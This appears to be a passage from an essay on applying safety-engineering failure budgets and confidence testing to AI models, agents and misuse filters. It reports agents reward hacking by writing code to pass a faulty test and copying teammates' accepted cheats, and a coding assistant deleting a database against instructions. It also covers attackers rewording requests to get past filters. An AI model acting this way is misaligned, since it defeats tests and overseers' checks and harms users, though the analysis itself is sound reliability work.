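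Khlaaf similarly argued in 2023 that general models have too many applications for anyone to evaluate their risk without a defined operating envelope. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from driverless cars and writing one for each application. A hospital could write one for a model that summarises discharge letters, but the model's developer could not do so for every customer. The developer also has to consider people who use the model in ways no customer intended.

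Misuse causes harm when the model succeeds at what someone asked it to do, rather than when it fails. Low reliability gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If a model completes a cyberattack in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a criminal who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A business that needed the model to do a job correctly ten times in a row, at the same success rate, would succeed in about one of every 10 million runs of ten.

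### Failure rates that depend on the wording

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, but Pai's sum over the operational profile still gives a failure probability. The error term e(x), which was either 0 or 1 for a frozen detector, can take any value between 0 and 1 for a language model.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation in agents built on 15 models. Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks of

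(2p − 1)²

Two agents can both be right 80% of the time and still need different remedies. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has a consistency of 1, and its operator could identify the tasks it fails and give them to people. An agent that solves each task on 80% of attempts has a consistency of 0.36 over many attempts. Its operator could run each task several times and take a majority vote, which would not help the first agent.

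All 15 models had low or modest consistency. Over two years of new releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Many agents also did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning.

The stated purpose of a task could also affect its error rate. Suppose an agent failed 1% of coding tasks when the instructions described them as routine maintenance, but 3% of the same tasks when described as a test of the agent. An error rate measured with one description would then be wrong for the other.

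Results also depend on the computing budget. In the simulated cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when agents could process ten times as much text, with no sign of levelling off. A developer could state the wording, purpose and budget along with each failure rate, much as a manufacturer states the temperature and pressure for a valve. But users choose all three and can change them with each request.

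Existing benchmarks are also too small to support a failure budget. One of the two that Rabanser and colleagues used has only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50. Solving all 26 would show, at 95% confidence, that an agent fails on fewer than 11% of similar tasks, which is not quite enough for SIL 1. Running each task five times gives more information about consistency but doesn't add new tasks.

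A benchmark's accuracy score also counts all failures equally. An agent might write a date in the wrong format or delete a company's database, as Replit's coding assistant did despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke safety rules less often and that most violations were of low or moderate severity. They still report safety separately from overall reliability, because an average could hide the fact that an agent causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks.

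### Agents that copy each other's mistakes

Errors can coincide because the same input is difficult for several models. When agents work together, one agent's error can also make another agent's error more likely.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

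Suppose a company gives a job to three agents in turn, and the result is dangerous only if all three cheat. If each agent cheated independently 7% of the time, this would happen in about 1 job in 2,900. If the first agent still cheated 7% of the time, but the second and third saw the accepted cheat and copied it 94% of the time, it would happen in about 1 job in 16, and testing each agent alone would not reveal the difference.

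Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to cheat every time, and it did. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone doesn't prove that they copied each other, since agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. Vaid's experiments that changed only the contents of the record provide stronger evidence.

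In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. An engineer who relied on the reviewer as a safeguard would have to allow for the extra cheats it must catch when cheating spreads this way.

The effect depends on the model and the situation. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, though most agents still cheated if the record already contained an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work. But they are large enough that a company running teams of agents should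 test whole teams before relying on a failure rate.

### A filter with a failure budget

The method works better for a narrow safeguard around a general-purpose model. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a model to answer customers' questions online. A filter checks each question first and must send every question about a child's dose to a pharmacist. If the filter misses one, the model answers it without a pharmacist. The figures in this example are illustrative.

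The chain receives 100 questions about children's doses a day, or 36,500 a year. It will tolerate one child harmed by a wrong answer in ten years. Tests show that the model gives a dangerous dose in 1 of 200 answers, and pharmacists estimate that one dangerous answer in ten would lead to harm, because most parents would check the packet. One miss in 2,000 therefore harms a child, and

acceptable misses per year = 0.1 harmed children per year × 2,000 misses per harmed child = 200

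The filter may miss at most 200 of 36,500 questions, or about 1 in 180. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, the chain would need to test it on about 550 real questions about children's doses and find no misses. Pharmacists could label that many in a few days. If the chain tolerated only one harmed child in 100 years, it would need about 5,500 questions.

The calculation is possible because the demand is clearly defined and the path from a missed question to a harmed child is short enough to estimate. Customers also have little influence on each other's questions, and the chain can sample its logs to see whether the questions are changing. The chain has to measure how often the model gives dangerous answers to questions that the filter misses, because a question worded strangely enough to get past the filter may also be one that the model misunderstands.

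The same miss rate would offer much less protection in a filter that blocks requests for help with building a weapon, because someone who wants to get past the filter can keep rewording the request, whereas a parent asks once. Even if each attempt had an independent 1 in 180 chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed.

Testers could count each person's whole effort as one demand, just as an obstacle detector's demand is an obstacle rather than a single image. A developer might give each of 300 testers a week to get past the filter. If none succeeded, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 people of similar skill would succeed in a week. This test would take almost six years of work, and real attackers might be more skilled or more patient.

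Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 policies and found that none sets a measurable limit of this kind for safeguards against misuse. As an example, they suggest that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around a model's safeguards should succeed. A developer that adopted this limit would have to say whether an attempt means one message or one person's sustained effort.

### One failure per million uses

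The pharmacy's filter handles 100 demands a day, but a widely used model may handle a billion. At that volume, a failure rate of one per million demands, which would be excellent for most software, means 1,000 failures a day. If 1 in 10,000 of those failures seriously harmed someone, about 36 people would be harmed each year.

The table shows how many failures different rates would produce at a billion uses a day, and how much failure-free use would demonstrate each rate at 95% confidence.

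| Failure rate | Failures | Failure-free use needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million uses | 1,000 a day | 4 minutes |
| 1 in a billion uses | 1 a day | 3 days |
| 1 in 365 billion uses | 1 a year | 3 years |

A developer could demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in a million in four minutes if it could recognise every failure. But a wrong answer about a medicine looks much like a right one, and the person who receives it may never report the result. The developer could instead have experts check a random sample, but they would have to check 3 million answers without finding a failure. At one answer a minute each, 100 people working around the clock would need about three weeks.

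The strictest rate in the table would require a three-year record. Developers usually retire a model sooner than that, and each new model would need its own record.

The choice of unit also affects whether a developer must make a model more reliable as its use grows. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each flight hour. The same limit applied to each use of a model would allow one failure a day at a billion uses a day, and two if use doubled. Under a limit on failures per year, a developer already at the limit would have to halve the model's failure rate per use if use doubled.
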